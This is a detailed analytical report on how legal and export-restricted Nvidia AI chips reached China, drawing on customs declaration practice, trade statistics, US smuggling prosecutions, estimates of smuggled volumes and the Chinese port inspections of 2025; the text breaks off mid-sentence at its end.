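Even the $4.6 billion is an upper limit on what reached China from that quarter's sales. Nvidia generally books a sale when it hands chips to its customer. A server maker in Taiwan that had bought H20s and still had them in its factory on 9 April presumably needed a US licence to send them to China. The reports don't show how many chips were held up this way. Some H20s that Nvidia sold in late 2024 probably also reached the mainland in early 2025, so arrivals and sales for a given quarter won't match exactly.

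### Who filed the declarations

Other companies often bought the chips from Nvidia and brought them into China for the internet companies. In its quarterly report, Nvidia calls server makers, distributors, board makers and system integrators its "direct customers". Cloud providers and consumer internet companies are mostly "indirect customers" that buy through these companies, though some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia and have another firm build the servers.

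Nvidia has only estimates of how much its indirect customers buy, based partly on purchase orders and internal sales data. Chinese customs has a similar problem, because the importer, declared user and units on the form all depend on how the companies arranged the deal. The table applies the declaration rules to four likely arrangements.

| How the chips reached an internet company | Importer | Declared user | What the form counts |
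| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign factory built servers and sold them to the internet company | Internet company | Internet company | Servers |
| A trading firm imported finished servers as the internet company's agent | Trading firm | Internet company | Servers |
| A Chinese server maker imported boards and built the servers itself | Server maker | Probably the server maker | Boards, possibly by weight |
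| A distributor imported cards before it had a buyer | Distributor | Distributor | Cards, possibly by weight |

ByteDance ordered almost 70,000 A800s, enough for about 8,750 servers with eight chips each. If a Chinese server maker had imported the boards and built the servers, customs would have recorded the boards under the server maker's name, along with boards for its other customers. A search for ByteDance's registration number would have found none of the boards, and officials would have needed the server maker's sales invoices to tell which were ByteDance's.

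The importer's identity matters less for a national total. A board adds eight chips to the country's stock whether a server maker or ByteDance imports it. Customs would still have to convert boards, servers and kilograms into chips, but it wouldn't need to know who ended up with them. Counting how many chips each company has would be much harder.

Nvidia's billing figures hint at how common the foreign-built route was. In the quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s, Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to customers in China, including Hong Kong. In the following quarter it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers but still billed $2.8 billion to China, according to Fortune (2025). If Nvidia's other Chinese sales were about the same in both quarters, it billed only about $2.7 billion of the H20 sales to China. It would have billed the remaining $1.9 billion or so elsewhere, most likely to server makers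 in Taiwan.

This is far from certain, since sales of other products may have grown in the second quarter. If those sales were only $0.9 billion in the first quarter, all of the H20s could have been billed in China. Sales billed in Singapore add to the uncertainty. Nvidia reported that more than 99% of the restricted data-centre chips it billed there were for American customers, but its list of those chips doesn't include the H20.

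Bonded zones could have hidden more of the chips' users. From January to July 2025, about $184 billion of China's imports went through logistics in customs-supervised zones and almost $118 billion through other bonded premises, together about a fifth of all imports (Shang 2025, *Decoding China's Imports in 2025*). If Nvidia's chips followed the same pattern, many first appeared in the records under the name of a warehouse or logistics company.

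### Whether the chips passed through Chinese customs

The A800s, H800s and H20s sold legally to China probably passed through Chinese customs, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. None of the reports on these purchases cites an import declaration or a customs count of the chips. They rely on Nvidia's accounts and on people at Nvidia, its buyers and its distributors, who know about orders and deliveries rather than customs filings.

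The closest thing to direct evidence is one sentence in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, from October 2025. The newspaper reported that before that autumn, customs had done little to stop chip imports "as long as appropriate duties were paid at the border". That suggests importers were routinely declaring Nvidia chips and paying duties on them, but the sentence doesn't mention specific models and the newspaper gives no source for it. Customs didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

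The stronger argument is that these importers had little to gain from hiding the chips. US rules allowed the sales, and China had not banned the chips, although Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were using guidance to discourage companies from buying the H20. A truthful declaration was therefore unlikely to get the goods stopped. Importers owed value-added tax at the border (about $1.6 billion on the estimated $12 billion of H20s in 2024), but a company that charges the tax on its own sales can normally deduct what it paid at import if it has the customs payment record. A small dealer selling for cash might gain from evading the tax, but ByteDance or a large server maker would gain almost nothing and would have hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment in its accounts with no record of how it entered the country.

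Even when a sale was legal, the importer could have understated the price or described the chips vaguely in the customs declaration. A distributor reselling a few hundred cards had more reason to do so than an internet company did. According to the same Financial Times story, some customs officials were checking in the autumn of 2025 whether companies had made false declarations about advanced chips in the past. It's unclear whether they found any involving the A800, H800 or H20.

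Customs services open only a small share of shipments, so chips can have "passed through customs" without an officer looking at them. For most of these servers, the agency probably received a form and a tax payment but did not independently check what was inside.

### Whether the published figures show the two waves

If importers declared more than a million H20s, the purchases should have raised China's recorded imports. Some tariff lines did rise, but H20s are hard to distinguish from the other goods counted on the same line.

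The most relevant customs line is labeled "central processing unit" in *China USD*, a compilation of Chinese customs data by the data company CEIC. Despite the name, it probably covers servers and similar machines, because customs groups it with computers and lists processor chips separately under integrated circuits. The line's median monthly value since 2001 is $141 million. It reached a record $1.33 billion in July 2024, when the H20 was on sale.

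The total for 2024 was $11.8 billion, according to CEIC's yearly figures. That is slightly less than the $12 billion analysts estimated for the H20s alone, before counting the rest of each server or China's imports of ordinary servers. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the million chips entered under other codes, such as the one for computer parts, or arrived in 2025, but the statistics don't show which.

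The rush of early 2025 is even harder to see in the statistics, because recorded imports fell while Chinese companies were placing record orders. The line came to $1.21 billion in January and $1.13 billion in February, both below the December 2024 figure. The fall isn't surprising, since the orders were still coming in and Nvidia's $4.6 billion quarter only began on 27 January.

The line rose by about $10 billion in 2025, to $21.9 billion. The H20s that Nvidia sold before the April halt, together with the other parts of the servers containing them, could account for perhaps half of that increase. Licensed H20 sales later in the year were too small to matter. The other half must have come from other sources, such as ordinary servers, higher component prices, or servers that importers declared even though US rules didn't allow their chips.

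One possible sign of A800 and H800 purchases is a peak in imports of complete computers, which are recorded on a separate line. These imports reached a record $418 million in December 2023, against a median of $151 million. The extra $267 million would pay for at most 27,000 A800s, even without the servers around them. The US had also stopped the sales in October, and air freight takes days, so chips shipped before then would normally have arrived well before December. Late deliveries from server makers might explain part of the peak, but so might a few large purchases of ordinary machines.

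Broader categories are even less useful. Electronics imports rose 12.6% from a year earlier, or about $26 billion, to $234.6 billion in the first five months of 2025, according to General Administration of Customs figures compiled by the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The H20s sold before the halt would account for less than a fifth of that increase, even if all of them had arrived by May.

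Figures by country have the same weakness. China's computer imports from Mexico rose 561% in 2025, to $2.3 billion, according to Opportimes' *Computer exports from Mexico to China grow by 561%* (2026). The article attributes the rise to the end of support for Windows 10 and demand for PCs that can run AI models. Shipments of AI servers, which Mexican factories also assemble, seem at least as likely an explanation, but the published total can't be used to distinguish between the two.

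Hong Kong's trade also grew during the wave of H20 purchases. The city's exports of office and data-processing machines rose 32.7% in 2024, to HK$541.5 billion (about $69 billion), according to the Hong Kong government (2025). Import volume from Taiwan grew 46% in January to April 2025, according to a later release from the Hong Kong government (2025). Both increases are consistent with H20 servers moving from Taiwan through Hong Kong to the mainland. But the export figure covers every destination and many kinds of machine, and the import figure covers every product, so neither measures how many H20s took that route.

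## How restricted Nvidia chips reach mainland China through smugglers and intermediaries

Chinese buyers have also obtained Nvidia chips restricted by US export rules, mainly A100s, H100s, H200s and the newer B200s. US prosecutors have described in detail how some of these chips left warehouses in the United States and Southeast Asia. They have said far less about how the chips entered China, because the US crime is sending them without a licence, regardless of what the importer tells Chinese customs.

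For most of these chips, outsiders therefore don't know whether Chinese customs has a true record, a false one or none. The largest consignments were too big to hide in cars or suitcases, so they probably crossed as ordinary freight with some kind of declaration. Small lots could have crossed undeclared.

### H100s and H200s relabelled as adapters

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. From October 2024 to May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to conceal what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

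The $160 million in the Hao Global case includes failed exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes, estimates from the plea deal that 1,776 Hao Global chips reached China. At $25,000 each, the price in another case the study lists, $160 million would have bought 6,400 chips.

The most detailed account of the methods comes from an affidavit against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing. Tyler Fox, a Commerce Department special agent, swore it in November 2025 to support a criminal charge, so it gives only the government's side. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the network bought chips through front companies that claimed to have customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where exports didn't require a licence. One Houston company, apparently Hao Global, bought at least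 $60 million of GPUs from an American supplier. At least $1.5 million of its funding came directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Fox traced its GPUs to China, some of them through Singapore and Malaysia.

Other goods went to warehouses in New York and New Jersey. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched two workers in New Jersey cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. One worker told the agent that the change was for "export purposes".

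A New York shipping firm had been filing US export forms for "adapter" goods since March. It stated that the goods needed no licence, left the export-control classification blank, and gave an air freight facility near Toronto as the destination. Fox also found a bill of lading from March for three pallets of "adapter groups", 23 pieces in all, with the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. Fox believes the pallets contained Nvidia accelerators.

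Much of what the agents found never left the United States. They detained 91 boards with eight H200s each (728 chips), 20 boards with eight A100s each, 31 servers and some other parts, together worth about $30.3 million. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods, so they sent six inspectors to check them and paid $1 million to get them back. In June, agents stopped another 85 A100s, worth about $663,000 and labelled "contactor controllers". The papers named a buyer in Germany until agents visited the warehouse, and then one in Taiwan. Because none of these chips reached China, Chinese customs has no import record of them.

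The chips that got through are harder to trace. If the 23 "adapters" went on from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, the importer could have repeated the false description, and the customs record would show 23 adapters without mentioning Nvidia. The importer would probably have had to understate the price too, which would also have reduced the tax, because an adapter priced like a board of eight H200s would look odd.

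But the labels were no longer needed once the goods had left the United States. The Hong Kong company could have issued a new invoice with the real product name, and the importer could then have declared the chips truthfully. One company in the case, an AI equipment supplier in Shenzhen, also provides services related to import and export declarations, so the network had people who knew how to file a Chinese declaration. Fox doesn't mention whether they filed one for these chips or what they wrote on it.

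Prosecutors have described similar methods in smaller cases. In Florida, they alleged that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping GPUs through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme got 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The Justice Department alleged that the conspirators lied about the GPUs' destination and received more than $3.89 million from China. In California, authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports of AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

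### Servers sent through Southeast Asia

The largest US prosecution concerns complete servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men connected to an American server maker, which the Associated Press identified as Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

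The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises an indictment alleging that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

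The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They don't give a total for shipments to China over the whole period or allege that all the servers were smuggled.

To get past inspections, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking replica servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. If any of the stickers came from real servers, those servers reached China without them and would be hard to find there by serial number.

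Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct violated its policies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up server exports to China, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

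The Justice Department's summary doesn't cover what happened at the Chinese border. Prosecutors mention messages about where in China the servers should go, but the summary doesn't name the places or a Chinese importer.

Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips. At the same ratio, $510 million of servers would contain about 16,000 chips, or 2,000 eight-chip servers in roughly three weeks. Such a server typically weighs more than 100 kilograms. Smugglers could not have moved that many in hidden compartments in cars, so most must have crossed as freight, for which the importer normally has to file a declaration.

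The importer seems most likely to have filed a true but vague declaration, giving the server's brand and model number but perhaps not its accelerators. It could have done this even though the boxes were unmarked, because importers work from the contract and invoice. It also had little apparent reason to lie, since an ordinary business could deduct most of the value-added tax, about $66 million on $510 million of servers, and Chinese customs had not yet begun its crackdown of autumn 2025. Still, brokers who allegedly forged papers for American inspectors may have been just as willing to deceive Chinese customs with forged papers.

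### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the New York indictment that connects the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China.

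Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the customers included a Chinese conglomerate with military ties. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

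Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks. In its September report, C4ADS concluded that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed imported, so it isn't an estimate of what went on to China.

Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI show that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but others may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't checked. In a letter about the company, the office of Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited a report that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data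 centre. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted.

Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says it is conducting an internal inquiry, according to Inquisitr. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China when the New York Times investigated it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Yet Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US lawmakers that the company had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Huang is hardly a neutral witness, because he has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, though the US attorney general has said there is no evidence that he broke the law. Singapore's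 government is investigating possible export-control violations, Tom's Hardware also reported.

Chinese customs should have no import record of the roughly 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, because they were outside China. Chinese companies can still use such chips. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a lawyer who said they can fairly easily get restricted chips by setting up local subsidiaries in the region. For the other 50,000, the public evidence doesn't show how many crossed the border or how they were declared. Adding all $4.6 billion to China's stock would include tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia had located elsewhere.

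### Shipments and purchases that name the chips

Some companies ship the chips openly. Using trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention.

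Another research group, All Eyes on Wagner (2025), used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One buyer, Suzhou Etron Technologies, received its goods through Vietnam. Vietnam's A100s came from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan, according to the same data.

These shipments are the most likely to be declared truthfully in China. If a Vietnamese exporter lists an A100 on its paperwork, the Chinese importer probably has an invoice with the same product name, and the declaration must match it. A false description would require changing papers that already exist in another country. This is only an inference, because the researchers used records from the exporting side.

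Researchers also can't tell from the shipments how often exporters describe chips honestly, because a search of trade data for "A100" misses every exporter who wrote "adapter".

Chinese institutions also name restricted chips in public contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identifies at least 56 restricted chips in procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth $1.7 million in total and averaging about $30,000 each. One buyer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, contracted for four A100s. The academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so at least one part of the Chinese government was openly buying chips that American officials were trying to keep out of China.

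C4ADS argues that universities and research institutes are a key channel for restricted hardware, and that large orders covering many products make the chips harder for US regulators to detect. But a contract doesn't show when a chip entered China. The academy's four A100s could have come from a reseller's old stock, imported with a valid declaration before the 2022 restrictions. The two A800s in a tender from Shanghai Maritime University could also have entered China before the October 2023 rule.

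### Seizures of hidden processors and graphics cards

Hong Kong and mainland customs officers do catch people hiding computer parts, but the cases look very different from the American ones.

| Date | Where | What officers found | Stated value | Average per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Shenzhen Bay, Hong Kong | 596 CPUs | HK$12 million | HK$20,100 |
| November 2025 | Heung Yuen Wai, Hong Kong | 1,386 CPUs and 1,700 solid-state drives | HK$4.77 million | HK$1,500 |
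| July 2026 | Shenzhen Bay, Hong Kong | About 225,000 electronic chips | HK$6.25 million | HK$28 |
| Not given | Shanghai Pudong airport | 44 graphics cards | Not given | Not given |

Officers X-rayed a car leaving for the mainland and found the 596 CPUs, the general-purpose processors used in every computer, in false compartments (Hong Kong Customs, 2024). X-rays also helped officers find the November haul, which drivers had hidden in one car's chassis and another's central console (Hong Kong Customs, 2025). The July chips were in the boot (Hong Kong Customs, 2026).

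None of the announcements mentions a data-centre accelerator. The July announcement doesn't identify the chips, but they can't have included many accelerators, because 67 H20s at the 2024 price of about $12,000 each would account for the whole HK$6.25 million. But four cases are a small sample, and customs services may not announce every seizure.

The likely motive is avoiding tax, since value-added tax on HK$12 million of CPUs would be about HK$1.56 million, enough to make a hidden compartment worthwhile. In *Chinese Customs Intercepts GPU Smuggling Attempt, Capturing 44 “Refurbished” GPUs*, an article on the Shanghai case, Zuhair attributes such attempts to retailers avoiding tax. An airport scanner had detected the cards in a traveller's luggage, and most were refurbished.

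Small lots of accelerators could travel the same way. The 85 A100s that American agents stopped in June 2025 fitted on a single pallet, and Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with six A100s. But the three Hong Kong seizures were worth only about $3 million in total, roughly the black-market price of six or seven eight-chip B200 servers in mid-2025. Even if officers caught only one such car in a hundred, the cars would have carried about $300 million of goods over two years, less than the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks in the New York case.

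### Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved

The published estimates use "smuggled" in the American sense. They therefore include chips that importers may have declared truthfully to Chinese customs.

*Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, by Lee and Li, recounts a July 2025 Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Sellers advertised on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and charged 3 million to 3.5 million yuan for a rack with eight B200s, about 50% above the standard price. The open advertising suggests they weren't worried about the Chinese police.

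At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,200 racks, or 18,000 B200s. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips because it assumes that nearly half were other models.

For 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a simple formula:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller per year

Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers advertising restricted chips. The think tank's model, as Epoch AI describes it, allows for roughly 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published estimate of 140,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per seller, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom.

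An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, later extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI published its own in April 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

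The three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for half of its model.

One half of Epoch AI's analysis estimates sales inside China. The other half starts with known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusts for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI converts all quantities into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed.

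The estimate depends heavily on guesswork, as a rough calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what is reported is accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. If investigators and journalists have discovered only a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 612,000. Epoch AI's median for this half is 530,000.

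The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI based its central figure of 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and uses a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. In the rough calculation, a 10% rate gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents and an 80% rate gives about 190,000.

The sales half gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combines the two halves into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either half's, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers tends to cancel out their errors. But both halves use some of the same cases and news reports, so the narrower range makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

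Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate because Megaspeed appeared to buy from Nvidia and a different server maker. In the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that Super Micro's servers also went to Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI's list may therefore include some chips twice and omit the 1,000 or more servers ordered through the Japanese company.

Even with these problems, the estimates suggest that smuggling has been large compared with legal trade. Epoch AI estimates that all the H20s China imported before the April 2025 restriction had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, a third of its median estimate for smuggled chips. Chinese customs has records of hundreds of thousands of accelerators that the US government never licensed for China if importers declared most of the smuggled chips truthfully, but a search of the database for Nvidia's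 model names would miss them if importers mostly wrote "adapter".

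## The port inspections of autumn 2025

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent officers to major ports to check chip shipments. They were looking first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which Beijing didn't want Chinese companies to buy. Some officials were also checking old declarations for false entries, which might have helped the government learn more about the chips already in the country.

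### From the July summons to the September instruction

On 31 July 2025, soon after Nvidia announced the H20's return to China, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting evidence. The regulator cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

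Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the alleged risks as "vulnerabilities and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or read its data. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 had such functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. But the worry is not absurd, because a chip that reported its position would show American officials where in China it was.

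Over the next few weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Companies could still read the guidance as leaving some room for ordinary commercial use.

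In mid-September the Cyberspace Administration went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The Financial Times, whose report cited three people, at first described this as an instruction to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips. It then removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) to match.

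In its October story on the ports, the Financial Times repeated the wider claim from the first version of its September story, that the regulator had told companies to end orders and testing of all Nvidia products. The paper may have learned more in the meantime, or a reporter may have repeated the claim by mistake. The corrected September story is the safer guide to what the regulator said that week. According to that story, a direct instruction covered the RTX Pro 6000D, the August notices covered the H20, and neither chip was under a published import ban.

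### What the newspaper's sources said

The October story combines claims with quite different amounts of support.

| Claim | Source |
| --- | --- |
| In the previous few weeks, customs had sent teams to major ports to check chip shipments strictly | Three people |
| The checks began as a way to make sure companies stopped ordering the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D | The same three people |
| Customs later extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled high-end models | One person |
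| Some officials looked at whether companies had made false declarations about advanced chips in the past | Two people |
| Customs coordinated the checks with the Cyberspace Administration | None given |
| An investigation of Tower Research, an American trading firm, belonged to the same campaign | None given |

Customs didn't respond to the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment. The story names no ports and gives no figures for shipments opened or chips stopped. It is therefore much better evidence that a campaign took place than of how large or effective it was.

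Other outlets quickly repeated the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it was. Reuters' *China tightens import restrictions on Nvidia, US chips* (2025), published the same day, attributes the inspections to the Financial Times. Reuters asked customs for comment and got no immediate answer.

Later events make the account more believable. Customs acted against the H200 in January 2026, and Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports that November, according to the AsiaOne story. The Chinese government was willing to use border controls to keep out chips that Washington allowed. But neither episode shows whether officers had opened boxes of H20s in September 2025, or what they found in old declarations.

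The claim about high-end chips, which comes from one person, would be the biggest change if true. An importer who truthfully declared an H100 and paid the tax had broken no obvious Chinese rule. Officers could have stopped H100s over tax evasion or false descriptions, but they would have needed some other ground to stop an honestly declared chip, and none appears in the story.

### How customs checks a shipment

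Chinese customs opens only some arriving shipments, which it chooses by risk. In the explanatory note to a 2023 draft of a new Customs Law, the General Administration of Customs described its risk and credit systems as mature practices that it wanted to write into the law. Under the draft, officials would set the rate and method of inspection according to the goods, the company's record and the industry.

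The draft revision of the Customs Law wasn't in force during the inspections. China adopted the law in 1987, overhauled it in 2000 and amended individual articles five times between 2013 and 2021. In 2025 the government was still preparing the revision for the legislature, according to China Briefing's *China's 2025 Legislative Agenda*. The draft mainly shows how the agency already worked and what extra powers it wanted.

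Under a January 2026 order, the General Administration of Customs sorts companies into five credit grades, from "advanced certified" to "seriously dishonest". The order took effect in April 2026, after the port campaign, but customs was already grading companies before then. A large server maker with a good record would normally expect few inspections, but in a campaign aimed at a product, officers have to check reputable importers as well.

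Officers check the documents first. They can compare the declaration with the contract, invoice and packing list, and see whether the price makes sense for the goods. Searching the declarations for "H20" would find only the chips that importers had declared truthfully. To find an H20 declared as something else, officers have to look for odd prices, unfamiliar companies or suspicious routes, and then inspect the goods.

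A scanner can show whether a box contains roughly what the importer declared. It works well for telling graphics cards from clothes, as with the 44 cards in a traveller's luggage at Shanghai's Pudong airport. It is much less useful for telling one accelerator from another, since H20 and H100 modules have almost the same shape.

Someone has to open the package to identify the model of the card inside. Article 28 of the Customs Law requires the importer to be there, move the goods, and unpack and repack them. When it thinks this necessary, customs can also open goods without the importer present and take samples. An officer can then read the label on a card, or have a technician install it in a machine to identify the model. For a server, the officer has to take off the lid, and a consignment of several hundred servers could take days to check fully.

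A 2025 notice from the General Administration of Customs lets officers carry out risk-based checks on goods at the gates of bonded zones. Companies must explain anything abnormal and can't use the goods in production until customs releases them. The zones must keep their gate records for at least three years, so officials can look up which trucks went in and out.

### The XFX graphics cards

An older case shows how such an inspection can uncover a false model name. In March 2022, officers from Shenzhen's Meilin and Huanggang customs offices inspected a company's declared imports at the Huanggang crossing from Hong Kong. They found three graphics cards with one label stuck over another. The models on the hidden labels didn't match the declaration, so the officers sent samples for identification. They concluded that 5,840 cards were not the models declared, according to the customs statement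 translated in PC Gamer's *$3M worth of AMD graphics cards seized by Chinese authorities*.

The cards were worth more than 20 million yuan, or about 3,400 yuan each. Customs didn't name the company, but Mayersen pointed out in *Chinese customs seize thousands of GPUs from XFX* that the customs video showed graphics cards made by XFX. They were gaming cards with AMD processors, so the case has nothing to do with Nvidia or US export controls.

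The labels on top apparently named cheaper models, according to TechPowerUp's *Thousands of Mislabeled XFX Graphic Cards Worth $3.15M Seized by Chinese Customs* (2022). That would have lowered the value-added tax, which is 13%, or about 2.6 million yuan on 20 million yuan of goods. The importer could have saved only part of this, since it would still have owed tax on the value it declared.

If the officers had missed the labels, the customs database would have listed the shipment as graphics cards of the wrong model, though possibly in the right quantity. This kind of false declaration distorts a count of AI chips less than "adapter" does, because an analyst would at least know to look at the shipment. But any total based on model names would still miss an H100 declared as a cheap graphics card.

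The case also shows how much detection depends on luck. The officers found 5,840 wrongly declared cards because they happened to see three badly disguised ones. The invented "SANDKYAN" labels in the American case covered Nvidia's labels in much the same way, and a neater disguise might have passed inspection.

### Audits after the goods have left the port

Under Article 45 of the Customs Law, customs can also audit an import for up to three years after releasing it, examining the company's accounts, its import documents and the goods themselves. For bonded goods, and goods imported with a tax reduction, the three years start when customs supervision ends. The General Administration of Customs' draft keeps these periods but covers only companies suspected of a violation. The law in force has no such condition, so in autumn 2025 customs could have audited a chip importer without suspecting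 it of a violation.

The time limit for punishment is shorter. The General Administration of Customs' penalty guidelines, in force since January 2024, rule out administrative penalties for violations that go undiscovered for two years. The period is five years if the violation harmed people's lives and health or financial security. Criminal cases have longer limits.

Applied to October 2025, the two periods divide Nvidia's chips rather neatly.

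| Ordinary imports | Could customs audit them in October 2025? | Could it still fine a newly discovered false declaration? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100s that arrived before October 2022 | No | No |
| A800s and H800s, November 2022 to October 2023 | Yes | Generally no |
| H20s, from early 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The audit limit applies to the company's books and goods, and does not stop customs from searching its own database for older declarations. But without an audit, officials reviewing a 2021 entry would have only what the importer wrote at the time and any documents customs had kept.

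### Small fines for false descriptions, large ones for unpaid tax

The penalty for a false declaration depends on what harm it did. These are the main ranges in the General Administration of Customs' guidelines:

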